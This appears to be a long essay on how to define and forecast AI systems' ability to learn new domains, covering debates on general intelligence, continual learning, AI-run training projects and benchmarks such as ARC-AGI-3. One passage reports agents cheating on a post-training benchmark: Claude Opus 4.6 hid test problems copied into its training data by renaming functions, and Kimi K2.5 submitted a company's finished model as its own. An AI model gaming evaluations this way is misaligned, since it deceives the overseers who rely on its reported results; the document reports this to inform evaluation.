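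LeCun, quoted in Fast Company's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided* (2025), says that people feel general because they are general across the problems they can imagine, and that there are many problems they can't imagine.

LeCun had given a more precise example in 2019, which Yampolskiy quotes. A hypothetical surgeon cuts the million or so nerve fibres that run from each eye to the brain and inserts a device that shuffles their signals, always in the same way. All the information still reaches the brain, but LeCun is confident that the brain would never learn to see as well as before, even if the operation took place in infancy, because its wiring relies on neighbouring fibres carrying neighbouring parts of the picture. If he is right, people have the sort of built-in preference that every successful learner needs according to the no-free-lunch theorem, and it stops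 working when that regularity is gone.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the kind of data it learns from, but said that generality depends on what the system's architecture could learn in theory. He argued that a general system could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He based this on the Turing machine, an idealised computer that has unlimited memory and can run any program, and he considers both human brains and AI foundation models to be approximate Turing machines. He also found it amazing that a brain that evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess, let alone science and the 747.

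Elon Musk sided with Hassabis. According to The Hans India's *Can AI Ever Match Humans?*, LeCun then said he objected mainly to using the word "general" for human-level intelligence, because humans are extremely specialised. Two months later, LeCun, Goldfeder and their colleagues gave a fuller answer in a paper. They deny confusing universal intelligence with general intelligence, because in their view humans have neither in Hassabis's sense. They doubt that the brain is even approximately a Turing machine. Even if it is, they say, a person with finite memory, time and attention can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

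Most of this disagreement disappears once the learning budget is explicit. Hassabis is defending a claim about reach, that T(d) is finite for every domain if the learner has as much time, memory and data as it needs. LeCun and his colleagues are denying that people can perform well under the limits they actually face. If a chess program examines 50 million positions before it moves, a person with a pencil and enough paper could do the same calculations, but at one position a minute, without sleep, they would take about 95 years. Hassabis and LeCun could both accept that a person can play as well as that program with unlimited time, but not in a game with a clock.

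Hassabis's wording goes too far in one respect. A Turing machine can *run* any program it is given, but learning means finding the right program from experience, and the prankster's series shows that no learner can always do that. The person with the pencil was told what to calculate and didn't have to discover it. Hassabis could limit his claim to tasks that occur in the physical world without losing much, since all his examples are tasks of that kind.

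His claim also has very little to do with how good AI is now. At Davos in January 2026, a month after calling foundation models approximate Turing machines, he described current systems as "nowhere near" human-level AGI (Fortune, 2026). The statements are consistent because the first concerns what such an architecture could learn in principle and the second concerns what systems could do at the time. LeCun doesn't measure intelligence by accumulated skill either. The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity* reports his view that intelligence shows when someone solves a new problem without prior training.

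### Whether human reach has a boundary

No mouse can learn chess. If no task is similarly impossible for humans to learn, then "every task some human can learn" covers nearly as much as "every task that occurs in the physical world".

In his book *The Beginning of Infinity*, the physicist David Deutsch calls people universal explainers. They guess at explanations, criticise the guesses and keep the ones that survive, and he sees no limit to what this process can eventually explain. A review on the website Fourmilab summarises the claim as covering anything people can explain either by persisting or by building the necessary tools, and it counts scientific instruments, computers and perhaps our own far more intelligent descendants among those tools.

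That last item makes the claim rather easy to satisfy. If people can explain something whenever they can build a machine that explains it, then every AI success adds to what people can do, and the third class grows to include whatever machines can do.

The alignment writer Thane Ruthenis reaches a similar conclusion in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* with a different argument, which compares intelligence to computation. A system either can run every program or it can't, and even very simple systems can. Ruthenis thinks general intelligence is all-or-nothing in the same way, and that people have it. We can imagine any mathematical object, and when one is too big to hold in mind, we can replace its parts with a summary. For example, we can treat a long sequence of chess moves as a strategy, or a crowd of traders as a market. If everything in the world can be described mathematically,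 people can in principle understand all of it. Some systems may be too complex to fit in a human head, but Ruthenis considers this a limit of quantity, which pen and paper can ease.

*The end of radical concept nativism* (2025) offers some support for this. It points out that many people master programming languages in which one can write any possible program, and that Turing modelled his machine on a human clerk doing sums. If human minds can already express every computation, learning cannot expand what they can express. But this is a claim about what a mind can represent, and a mind may never find some of the thoughts it could represent.

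One reply in the online discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* is that a large enough difference in quantity amounts to a difference in kind. A truly universal machine needs infinite memory, which nobody has. Finite memory limits the theories a person can entertain, and a theory beyond that limit is out of reach in every sense that matters to that person. Nobody can wipe and reload a brain either, so people may be stuck with the categories they were born with.

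Yampolskiy lists tasks that unaided people seem unable to do. Narrow AI systems can estimate a face from a voice and recover a password from the sound of typing, and he doubts that any person could learn to do either. He also quotes Chollet on more familiar weaknesses, such as thinking in four dimensions and multiplying ten-digit numbers, which takes more working memory than people have. People are fairly good at finding a short route through a set of points, but when asked for the *longest* route, they do worse than a crude rule that always goes to the farthest point next.

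Yampolskiy also proposes testing whether a task is beyond human learning by estimating how fast a person can take in what it requires and checking whether 120 years would be enough. Someone who studied one example a second for 120 years without a break would get through about 3.8 billion, so no human could learn a skill that needed a trillion examples, though a computer might learn it easily. This tests speed, with a human lifetime as the bound B, so it doesn't refute Deutsch or Ruthenis, who set no time limit.

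Nearly all of Yampolskiy's examples also assume that the person has no computer. People with computers can recover passwords from typing sounds, using systems that researchers built. Whether some tasks are beyond humans therefore depends mostly on the tools and time they are allowed. A great many useful tasks are beyond a person with one lifetime and no tools, but nobody has shown that any are beyond humans with unlimited time and tools.

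### More and less general

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take a position between these two in *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, part of the online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They agree with LeCun that human intelligence isn't universal, and that people can't learn to play chess as well as the best programs, "at least within the time limits of the game". But they think generality comes in degrees, and that people have a great deal of it. A falcon can dive through the air at 240 miles an hour, and a sperm whale can dive miles below the sea. People have gone faster and deeper in machines they designed, even though a talent for aircraft or submarines never benefited our ancestors.

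Machines also differ in how general they are. Deep Blue could play chess but not even draughts. A variant of the first algorithm to master Go broke records in chess and also excelled at Atari video games. It couldn't do everyday tasks such as fetching milk from a shop, but it was clearly more general than Deep Blue.

Yudkowsky often makes this point by comparing humans with chimpanzees. Chimpanzees have brains about a third the size of ours and share most of our DNA, but people learn an enormous variety of things that chimpanzees never will. This gap is remarkable even though no mind can solve everything. An AI might surpass us by a similar margin and still be unable to break a good cipher.

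This seems the most sensible of the three positions, and it spares a forecaster from deciding whether humans "really" are general. But it doesn't provide a scale. Yudkowsky and Soares admit they have no formal way to measure generality and wish somebody would develop one. Two minds may also each be able to learn things the other can't. Yampolskiy notes that human abilities aren't a superset of other animals' abilities, and an AI could easily learn many things that people can't while failing at some that they can. One has to decide which domains count before saying which of two such minds is more general.

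### Choosing a class for a forecast

For most takeoff forecasts, the best choice is probably a dated list of the kinds of work people are paid to do, including physical work. The forecaster can add any unpaid activity that matters to the forecast, such as fighting a guerrilla war.

A list like this is finite, so a single deadline can cover all of it. Every item is also known to be learnable because people have learned it, and one can look up how much training they needed. If it takes six years to train a lawyer, an AI that needs six weeks is fast and one that needs sixty years is slow. No such comparison exists for a task that nobody has done. Paid work also includes most of what would drive a takeoff, from AI research to chip design to building power stations.

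The date on the list matters because machines change which work people are paid to do. Yampolskiy quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who pictured human abilities as a landscape and computers as a slowly rising flood. Arithmetic was in the lowlands, and human calculators lost their jobs to computers long ago. If "paid work" means whatever people are paid for at the moment, each job drops off the list soon after machines take it over. The list would then always consist of things AI can't yet do, so no system would ever complete it.

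Useful tasks that no human can do should go on a separate list, although Goldfeder and colleagues include them in their definition. These tasks help show when a system has become superintelligent. But including them would push back a forecaster's date for L, when a system can first learn any domain, perhaps by years.

A class that is too wide can produce almost any forecast. If it includes every computable task, L never arrives, because of the prankster's series, and a sceptic might conclude that there is nothing to worry about. If it includes only problems with checkable answers and there is no time limit, L arrived in 1973 with universal search. Yampolskiy defines AGI as a system that can learn anything learnable. He reasons that it would have the abilities of every narrow AI and so equal superintelligence, and concludes that the debate over takeoff speed "resolves to hard takeoff, from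 definitions". But a system that can learn anything has not necessarily learned it yet, so he has assumed that no time passes between L and E.

If the class of domains is too narrow, the takeoff clock starts too soon. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by outperforming humans at "most economically valuable work", and Hassabis has defined it by the cognitive tasks that humans can do. Suppose desk work makes up 55% of the value of all work. A system that could learn every desk job but no manual one would then satisfy either definition, if the definition were restated in terms of what a system can learn. A forecaster could reasonably start the clock there, but couldn't then assume that machines will soon build their own chip factories, because the class doesn't include manual tasks such as laying concrete or repairing a pump.

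As Yampolskiy says, an AI can be dangerous if it is superior to people in just a few strategic domains, so a system that doesn't cover the list isn't necessarily safe. A system that could never learn plumbing but was better than anyone at breaking into computer networks wouldn't be general by this standard, but a government would still need to prepare for it.

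## Deciding how the system learns and who picks the domain

Suppose running a restaurant is on the forecaster's list, and three developers each say their AI can learn to do it. The first gives a model the owner's handbook and last year's accounts to read. The second puts a model to work in the restaurant and lets its weights change as it gains experience. The third spends a year collecting records from hundreds of restaurants, builds a simulated restaurant, and trains a model in it.

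All three cases might end with a competent manager. But in the third, the developer's staff did much of the work we seem to credit to the AI when we say it "learned", and in every case a person decided that the AI should learn about restaurants. People who say a system "can learn X" usually leave out both facts, which affect how long the learning takes, what it costs and what the system still knows a month later.

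### Learning from the working input

In-context learning takes the least effort. Somebody supplies documents, examples or instructions, or the model finds them by searching and trying things out. This requires no training run, so the model can start work within minutes. It can be enough even for quite unfamiliar problems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions.

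When the session ends, only the text that the model or its user saved remains, and the model must read it again next time. If a restaurant's notes run to 100,000 words and the model reads all of them for each of 200 decisions a day, it reads 20 million words a day, though developers can reuse some of that work from one query to the next.

One advantage is that the model can't lose earlier skills, because nothing inside it has changed. *DYNA* (2026) takes this approach by design, storing new information outside the model in a database of facts and the links between them.

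But saved notes can also mislead a model. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares several ways of learning on sequences of tasks in which new domains appear and old facts go out of date. Methods that rewrite the model's prompt (its standing instructions and notes) adapted quickly to each new stage but did worse on later ones.

Khurram Javed, who founded the company Oak Lab with the reinforcement-learning pioneer Richard Sutton, thinks context isn't enough for a model to learn. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he says new context only triggers responses the model already learned in training. He contrasts this with people who lose proprioception, the sense of where their limbs are. They can't walk at first, but over two or three years they relearn how by watching their feet. Their brains replace something that had been true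 for twenty years, which presumably wouldn't have happened if they had only been told to watch their feet.

### Changing the weights during use

In continual learning of the weights, the model does some work and gets feedback, and software turns that feedback into further training. The model then keeps the new skill and no longer has to read about it. Javed cites two existing models from Cursor, a code editor company, as examples. As he understands it, Cursor collects data from thousands of users or more and makes one update from the whole batch. He would rather teach his own copy something specific than compete with 100,000 other people over what a shared model learns.

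The main danger is catastrophic forgetting, in which learning one skill damages others. A model uses the same weights for many skills. When the training software adjusts them to reduce the model's mistakes in ordering fish, it measures only those mistakes, so it can change a weight that the model also needs for contract law. *CLaaS* (2026) cites evidence that larger language models forget more.

Researchers have several remedies. Rehearsal mixes old examples, or imitations that the model generates itself, into the new training. *CLaaS* rehearses the model's experiences from deployment. Another method, elastic weight consolidation, estimates how much each weight matters to earlier skills and makes the important ones costly to move. The training software then tries to keep this total low:

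error on the new task + strength × Σ importance × (change in weight)²

Suppose the strength is 1, and one weight has an importance of 10 while another has an importance of 0.1. Moving the first by 0.5 adds 2.5 to the total, while moving the second by the same amount adds only 0.025, so the software will mostly change the second. Low-rank updates instead limit the damage by letting the weights change only in a few combined directions.

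All of these protect old skills by restricting or diluting what the model learns next, which is a problem if the old skill is wrong. A restaurant manager, for example, needs to remember how to cost a dish but forget last year's price of butter. In the comparison in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, distillation methods, which train a model to imitate better-informed answers, built up knowledge steadily but struggled to replace outdated facts.

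Networks can also lose plasticity, meaning they become worse at learning anything new after long training on a changing stream of tasks. Sutton's group at the University of Alberta developed a remedy called continual backprop, which keeps resetting a few of the least useful units so that some are always fresh. Sutton says the ideas behind it make catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" too. He may be right, but the algorithm's best-known results concern plasticity, which is a different problem from retaining what a network has already learned.

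*Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) describes training Qwen3 models on twenty facts, one after another. Varied examples of a fact helped the models use it in new questions more than strict repetition did, but they could still recite a newly learned fact more easily than they could use it. Some facts that a model no longer gave in its answers still affected the probabilities it assigned, so some apparent forgetting may be a failure to retrieve. NEC Labs America's *Updating What AI Knows Without Breaking What It Already Knows* (2026) reports that a method called RILKE stayed accurate across 1,000 changes to a model's knowledge, without retraining and without harming general reasoning. Both results concern separate facts, though, and knowing a thousand facts about restaurants would not be enough to manage one.

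Besides the risk of forgetting, updating a released model can void its certification, which *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues is a bigger burden than the computing time. Between release and retirement, a model accumulates test results, safety reviews and outside approvals, all of which refer to one exact set of numbers. If those numbers change, somebody may have to repeat the checks. If 500 restaurants each had a copy that learned on the job, there would soon be 500 different models to check. The method in *In-Cell Learning* is meant to let a model keep learning without changing the released file. Of the eight steps in the argument for it, one rests on a proof, six rest on measurements, and the last is still open.

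### Running a development project

The third developer's route has more steps. The staff first choose the job and decide how to measure success. They collect records from people who have done it well, and perhaps build a simulation for a model to practise in. They then train the model, try it in real restaurants, find out where the simulation was wrong, correct it and train again. When they are satisfied, they release a model whose weights stay fixed.

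Every copy then has the skill from its first day, which can justify an enormous effort. But that effort counts toward the learning budget. Twenty people working on the project for six months put in about 20,000 hours, so a claim limited to 50 hours of human help doesn't cover this route.

To see who is doing the work, Javed asks who would generate the training data if all the engineers at the big AI labs went on holiday. His example is a drone that navigates by echolocation, like a bat. He thinks artificial data could not teach a drone to do this until human experts had worked out which data to produce, whereas a drone that learned from its own flights could practise without the experts. When an interviewer replied that some self-driving car companies had trained mostly in simulation, Javed asked how many engineers had built the simulators and how often they had to correct them after the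 cars drove on real roads.

Sutton adds that any simulation will be far smaller than the world. It can't include what is in another person's mind, for instance, and much of a restaurant manager's job is dealing with that. He calls synthetic data "a big mistake". This seems too strong, since simulation evidently helped the car companies, but the warning is fair for jobs that nobody knows how to simulate.

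### Whether the restaurant project matters for takeoff

Two AI safety researchers, Steven Byrnes and Ryan Greenblatt, disagreed about how much the choice of route affects a forecast. Byrnes was responding to people who expect AGI to come from language models. They accept that fitting an AI to each new job takes research and development, but they expect other AIs to do that work eventually. Byrnes thinks this vision isn't radical enough, because nobody will need to do that work at all. He argues that eight billion people share basically one brain design, and any of them who wants to do industrial design can just figure it out. He expects that copies of a single AGI design could do the same.

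Greenblatt didn't think it mattered much whether an AI learned a job through a general method of continual learning or through training in practice environments that AIs had created, as long as the process was quick and cheap. Either way, the result would be an AI that could do the job. People also have to work out how to learn a skill, and they go to school.

Byrnes answered that believers in the project route, when asked how an AI would learn to run a restaurant, will talk about training it on a giant set of emails and files from successful owners, or about building a "Sim Restaurant". No human restaurant owner has ever done these things, and they are often slow or expensive, or even impossible because the necessary data may not exist.

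He also narrowed the dispute a lot by conceding that if such projects were always about as quick, cheap and feasible as a sped-up, superhuman version of human learning, it wouldn't matter much for takeoff what they consisted of.

Greenblatt granted that the two kinds of learning differ but expected the difference to have little effect on takeoff speed. He thought restaurant work was easy enough that an AGI probably wouldn't need a simulator, although one might improve its performance. He added that people would also benefit from building their own training material for hard tasks, especially if one person could learn something once and pass it to every copy of themselves. He expected AIs eventually to match humans without special projects on any task that humans manage without them, and to keep using such projects where the better performance justified the effort.

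They also disagreed about sample efficiency. Byrnes thinks the term is often misleading because people do things nobody has done before, for which there are no samples. Greenblatt replied that you can still compare how much a person and an AI learn from the same data, at least when a task involves learning.

The remaining disagreement is mostly about how long the projects take. Suppose a restaurant project needs six months of engineering and six months of waiting to see how real restaurants fare. AI engineers who work fifty times as fast as people would cut the engineering to less than four days, but the project would still take just over six months. Byrnes's learner would also have to wait to find out whether a new menu sells, but it might need only a few such results and could earn money in the meantime. Greenblatt's view therefore looks stronger for jobs with plentiful records or quick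 feedback, such as programming, and Byrnes's for jobs with neither.

### Jobs that nobody can train for directly

In 2020 Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, drew a distinction that helps identify the difficult jobs. In the task-based approach, developers optimise a system separately for each task. Ngo compares this to electricity, a general technology that still has to be adapted to every use. In the generalisation-based approach, a system handles new tasks with little or no task-specific training by reusing what it learned elsewhere. His example was GPT-2, an early language model that had learned only to predict the next word but set records on several other language tasks.

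Ngo expected the task-based approach to make a lot of progress wherever data was plentiful, perhaps enough to automate most of the tasks in medicine, law and mathematics. But he doubted that it would produce a good chief executive. Hiring and strategy depend on the company's industry, culture, rivals and governments, and on how all of these will change over decades. Nobody can simulate that very well, and there are too few chief executives to supply as much data as reinforcement learning usually needs. Human executives can do the job because they bring general skills from childhood and earlier work, almost none of which was practice at running a company.

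He regards the two approaches as ends of a spectrum, and current models fall somewhere between them. A developer can run one huge project to teach a model general skills, and the model then learns a particular job from the input it receives while working. If that works, nobody needs a separate restaurant project. A developer's claim that its model can learn any job therefore leaves open how much new data and training each additional job takes.

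Some sceptics conclude that even an enormous stock of fixed skills isn't general intelligence. They cite AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that reached the top league of the computer game StarCraft II. Its win rate eventually levelled off, and some leading players suspected that the league was so small that the same people met it repeatedly and learned its weaknesses. A program with fixed skills might beat a professional in a best-of-five match played in one sitting but lose a best-of-a-hundred match spread over a month. The sceptics argue that most jobs resemble the longer match because circumstances keep changing. They also point to jobs with hardly any training data, such as psychotherapy, where privacy rules out most recordings.

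This is a good argument for treating competence and learning ability separately, but it proves less about current systems than the sceptics think. A model with fixed weights can still adapt to its opponent through its working input, and it can also discover new things. GPT-6 Astra, for example, has helped to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. The objection does apply to a system that needs a new project every time its job changes.

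### AI agents that run the project

Greenblatt's position depends on AIs being able to carry out development projects themselves, and researchers can now measure part of this ability. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on post-training, the stage that turns a base model, which has only learned to predict text, into a useful assistant. Each agent received a small base model, a target test, internet access, one powerful graphics chip and ten hours, but no training data or starter code. The benchmark used four base models and seven tests covering mathematics, programming, science, health advice, creative writing and the use of software tools.

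In one run, for example, Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve a model that scored zero on a first sample of short programming problems. The agent searched the web for a dataset, filtered out examples that overlapped with the test, and began training on about 203,000 examples. Nearly six hours later, training timed out 38% of the way through. The agent cut the dataset to 20,000 examples, trained again, found a missing configuration file, and tried once more with 30,000 examples. The final model scored 37.3%. The attempt took 9 hours and 20 minutes and cost $4.62 for the use of Claude, plus at most about $30 for the chip.

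Results on the benchmark have improved quickly. The later scores in this table come from *TrainExplorer* (2026), which presents a team of agents built specially for the task.

| What produced the model | Weighted average score |
|---|---|
| No post-training | 7.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.9% |
| No post-training, but a few worked examples in the prompt | 18.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.2% |
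| TrainExplorer, using the model GLM-5.2 | 39.0% |
| The companies that released the base models | 51.1% |

The third row shows that adding a few examples to the working input, which takes almost no effort, improved the base models more than post-training by Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. Rank and colleagues also expected the improvement from 7.5% to about 30% to be relatively easy, because base models often fail by putting answers in the wrong format, which ordinary training can fix. The best agents now score above that range.

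Agents have already beaten the companies on narrow targets. One agent trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to score 89% on a test of writing correct commands for other software, while Google's own version scored 67%. But the agent only had to do well on that one test, while Google was building a general-purpose assistant. Running a restaurant takes many skills, so the overall gap of 12 points is probably the better guide.

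Models can be trained to get better at training other models. Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*, built a pipeline that automatically turned research papers and existing tests into 281 practice environments, each requiring an agent to improve a model. They recorded frontier models working in these environments, threw out the poor attempts and trained a smaller model on the rest. The smaller model's PostTrainBench score rose from 13.1 to 29.95, slightly above GPT-5.5's 27.8 in the same set-up. Greenblatt's argument depends on this kind of result, because software built most of the practice environments and also ran the training.

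Still, these environments were easier to build than a restaurant environment would be. Gao and colleagues kept only tasks for which they could find a real dataset and a reliable way to score answers, and they removed tasks on which an AI judge's verdicts varied a lot. A restaurant's records are private, and its results depend on the weather and the neighbours as well as on its manager.

Other evidence on AI doing AI research is mixed. In Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, 18 models worked alone to improve the method for training a small language model. The best, Fable 5, closed 81.7% of the gap to the human record. But Owen (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, draws the early conclusion from a different evaluation that AI cannot yet do so. Improving a known method against a clear score is easier than running a whole research programme, which may explain some of the difference.

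Agents also cheat. Rank and colleagues used an AI judge to look for forbidden shortcuts, and it flagged Claude Opus 4.6, their best performer, in 12 of 84 runs. In one of them, it had copied test problems into the training data and changed the function names, which hid the copying. Another agent, Kimi K2.5, failed repeatedly to train its model and then submitted the company's finished version. A forecaster who counts on AI-run projects therefore has to allow for a person or another system to check whether the new skill is real.

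### Choosing what to learn

In all of these experiments, people picked the target. A learner that works without direction also has to notice that it lacks a skill, judge whether the skill is worth having, find a way to practise and know when to stop. For example, a restaurant owner who keeps running out of cash might realise that she doesn't understand her accounts. She then has to decide whether to learn bookkeeping or pay a bookkeeper, and if she learns it, she should stop well before she qualifies as an accountant.

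Choosing which domain to learn is separate from learning ability. A brilliant student could learn any subject a teacher assigned without ever choosing one, and a mediocre student could be good at choosing subjects. A claim about T(d) normally counts time from when somebody assigns the domain, so it leaves out the time the learner would need to find out that the domain mattered.

Researchers have tried for decades to build agents that set their own learning goals, and a common approach is to reward learning progress. Suppose an agent can practise three games. It already wins the first 99% of the time, the second is pure chance, and in the third its win rate has risen from 20% to 35% over the past hour. An agent rewarded for success would stay with the first game, and one rewarded for surprise might stay with the second forever. An agent rewarded for progress picks the third and leaves once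 it stops improving, but this reward doesn't measure whether the third game is useful.

In November 2026 a team led by Jiajun Fan published a method in which a language model repairs itself. According to *An AI Model Just Rewrote Its Own Weights* (Faisal, 2026), the researchers let a model with 27 billion weights run itself and gave it access to those weights and to its own graded answers to maths problems. The model compared its finished answers with those that had run out of room, found a pattern of internal activity that distinguished them, and edited its weights to weaken that pattern. Its accuracy on 490 unseen problems then rose by 6.6 percentage points, or about 32 more correct answers. A second, independent session also produced a significant improvement.

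The researchers also tested whether a model could repair a deliberately broken version of itself. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Downes (2026) notes that larger models did better, and he thinks people may come to cite the paper as a major turning point. The paper does show a model diagnosing a weakness and choosing how to fix it without an engineer. But people chose mathematics as the domain and supplied the grades, and the main edit probably helped the model finish answers more than it taught it new mathematics. A model that had never heard of restaurants wouldn't discover from those grades that it needed to learn about them.

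PostTrainBench gives some evidence on the other parts of choosing. The agents were good at finding practice material on the web, but poor at judging when to stop. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Codex typically quit after two or three of their ten hours, although longer runs tended to score higher. The agents were also slow to abandon a method. According to *TrainExplorer*, Claude Code switched to a different training strategy only 9.5% of the time, while the specially built team switched 37.5% of the time. That team has one agent that proposes changes, another that carries them out and a third that works out what each change did, and it starts from a library of more than 300 papers. So part of the weakness seems to come from how people set the agents up, and that part may not take long to fix.

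Sutton and Javed describe a more complete self-directed learner. It would build its own model of the world from experience, practise in that model and correct it whenever the world differed from it, so no engineer would have to maintain the simulator. Sutton says he knows of no system that really learns such a model and then plans with it, and Javed adds that a system would have to discover its own abstractions to do so.

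A forecast doesn't always need a learner like that. An employer can assign the jobs, and most employers would probably prefer to. But if people must choose each domain, approve the data and check the result, AI can spread through the list only as quickly as they can do that work. The claim should therefore specify either "any domain that its operator assigns" or "any domain that it finds it needs", and the human help in the budget should include any staff who run the project.

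| | Human apprentice in a restaurant | Typical model in 2026 | Fully self-directed learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the domain? | She chooses the trade, and her employer chooses most of the tasks | The developer chooses what to train, and the user chooses the task | The system, including when to stop |
| Who gathers the data? | She learns from daily work, which the employer and customers provide | Mostly the developer, though agents can find public data for an assigned task | The system, from its own experience and any simulator it builds |
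| Who does the training? | She practises, and a more experienced colleague corrects her | The developer's staff and software, though agents can train small models | The system |
| Who checks the result? | Her employer, and eventually the customers | People and tests they have designed, sometimes with an AI judge | The system as it learns, though anyone relying on it would still want an outside check |

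## Testing whether a system can learn a domain it has not met

Suppose a developer says its AI can learn any kind of tax work in 100 hours. An examiner can't check this with American or German tax, because the AI's training data probably includes thousands of pages about both. But she could invent a country, write a tax code for it and test the AI on it as follows.

1. Choose a domain that the system's training did not cover. The examiner writes the tax code after the model's training has ended, and keeps it off the internet.
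2. Fix the standard and the learning budget before anyone starts. The standard might be 90% of tax returns completed without an error. The budget might be 100 hours, 300 practice returns with corrections, $5,000 of computing power and no human teacher.
3. Measure competence before any practice. The system fills in some returns without having seen the code, and whatever it gets right comes from what it already knew.
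4. Record the whole learning curve. Every ten hours the system completes a fresh set of returns. The examiner doesn't tell it which ones were wrong, because that would give it extra practice.
5. Give human novices the same budget. People with no tax training get the same code, the same practice returns and the same 100 hours.
6. Retest earlier skills. The examiner checks whether the system can still do American tax as well as before, since the invented rules might have displaced the real ones. A few weeks later she also checks whether it still knows the invented ones.

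This tests only one domain. To claim that the system can learn any domain, she would have to repeat the test in several unrelated domains, with several fresh copies of the system in each, because a single copy might succeed by chance.

### Comparing learning curves

Suppose two systems take the test. System A completes 70% of returns correctly before any practice and gains 1 percentage point for every ten hours. System B starts at 10% and gains 10 points for every ten hours. After t hours their scores are

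A = 70 + 0.1t

B = 10 + t

and they are equal when 0.9t = 60, which is after about 67 hours, at nearly 77%.

On the first day, A is a far better tax preparer than B but a much worse learner. A one-off test at any time in the first 67 hours would therefore rank the two the wrong way round for learning ability. Going from 70% to 80% may be harder than going from 10% to 20%, so it is fairer to use the full curves to compare A and B over the same stretch. A takes 100 hours to get from 70% to 80%, and B takes ten.

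Which system has the shorter T(d) still depends on the standard. If the standard is 75%, A needs 50 hours and B needs 65, because A has a head start. If the standard is 90%, B needs 80 hours and A needs 200, twice the budget.

Real learning curves also change slope. If B levelled off at 60%, it would never catch up with A, and no one could have predicted this from its first 40 hours. The examiner therefore has to keep measuring until the budget runs out.

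### Games without instructions

No published test follows all six steps. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, probably comes closest. Chollet co-founded the foundation, and the test reflects his view that intelligence is efficiency at acquiring new skills.

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, and has up to five keys, an undo button and a way to select a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. According to the foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the designers left out letters, numbers and familiar pictures. A player needs only very basic ideas, such as that objects persist and that things fall or bounce. Each game has several levels, and the later ones combine what the player learned earlier. The foundation published 25 games as a demonstration and kept 110 harder ones private.

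For the human baseline, ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only the games that at least two of them finished. Its claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that some people solved each one, and a typical person might well fail some of them.

For each level that an AI finishes, it receives

level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)²

up to a maximum slightly above 100%. The human figure is roughly that of the median person who finished the level. If that person needed 10 actions and the AI needed 100, the AI gets 1%. An unfinished level earns nothing, and later levels count for more. Only moves in the game count as actions, so an AI can think for as long as it likes between them.

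At launch, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, with 0.5%. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% later that month. Opus 5 solved five games that no model had solved before, partly by translating them into algebra.

Scores since then depend heavily on the harness, the software that shows the model the game, passes on its moves and determines what information carries over from one move to the next. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* distinguishes two kinds. The Standard harness carries over only the notes the model selects, while the Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's reasoning and condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives that model's scores with both harnesses, and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives more recent scores. The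 right-hand figure for Claude Fable 5.2 is from the ARC Prize results table, which doesn't name the harness.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter or best listed score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

GPT-6 Astra also used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. It wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the game's state.

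Many other current models score poorly in the same results table, including Grok 4.7 (10.1%), an October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (5.8%) and Claude Haiku 5.5 (2.8%). But a weaker model can do much better with the right software around it. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent built on an open model that ran without internet access on a single graphics chip for nine hours. The agent tested guesses about a game's rules in short bursts of moves, and kept files of confirmed rules, rejected rules and reusable code. It scored 75.6% on the public leaderboard of the foundation's 2026 competition without any training on the test games.

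### New rules from text and examples

Much of what people learn comes from books and worked examples, so examiners also need tests that give the system something to study. In a well-known early test from 2024, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro used a grammar book and word lists in its prompt to learn to translate into Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers. It did about as well as a person who had studied the same material.

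Since then, researchers have increasingly asked models to find the rules for themselves. In the database test described earlier, for example, an agent has to notice which prices are in cents. *DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026) uses text games with hidden rules, and compares a model's progress with and without being told the rules. If a model fails even when told the rules, its problem is planning rather than discovery. The team also rewrote the logic of five ARC-AGI-3 games as short strings of text to see how much of the difficulty was visual. They call the comparison crude because some of those puzzles are spatial by nature.

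None of these tests measures exactly how new the material is. The invented tax code, for example, still relies on the familiar idea of a tax code. *Knowledge Transfer Between Simple Discrete Worlds* (Gangloff and Hůla, 2026) deliberately varies how new the material is. Its "worlds" are Sudoku-like puzzles on a six-by-six grid, in which every row and column must contain the numbers 1 to 6. Each world adds two to four rules from a pool of 49. One rule forbids equal numbers a knight's move apart. Another makes each number in row 6 three higher than the number in the same column of row 1, wrapping from 6 back to 1.

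The experiment used small neural networks, each with just over a million weights, trained on puzzles from 500 worlds. One network got no information about the extra rules, another got a short symbolic description of them, and another got two solved puzzles from the same world. The table shows the share of test puzzles that each network completed perfectly.

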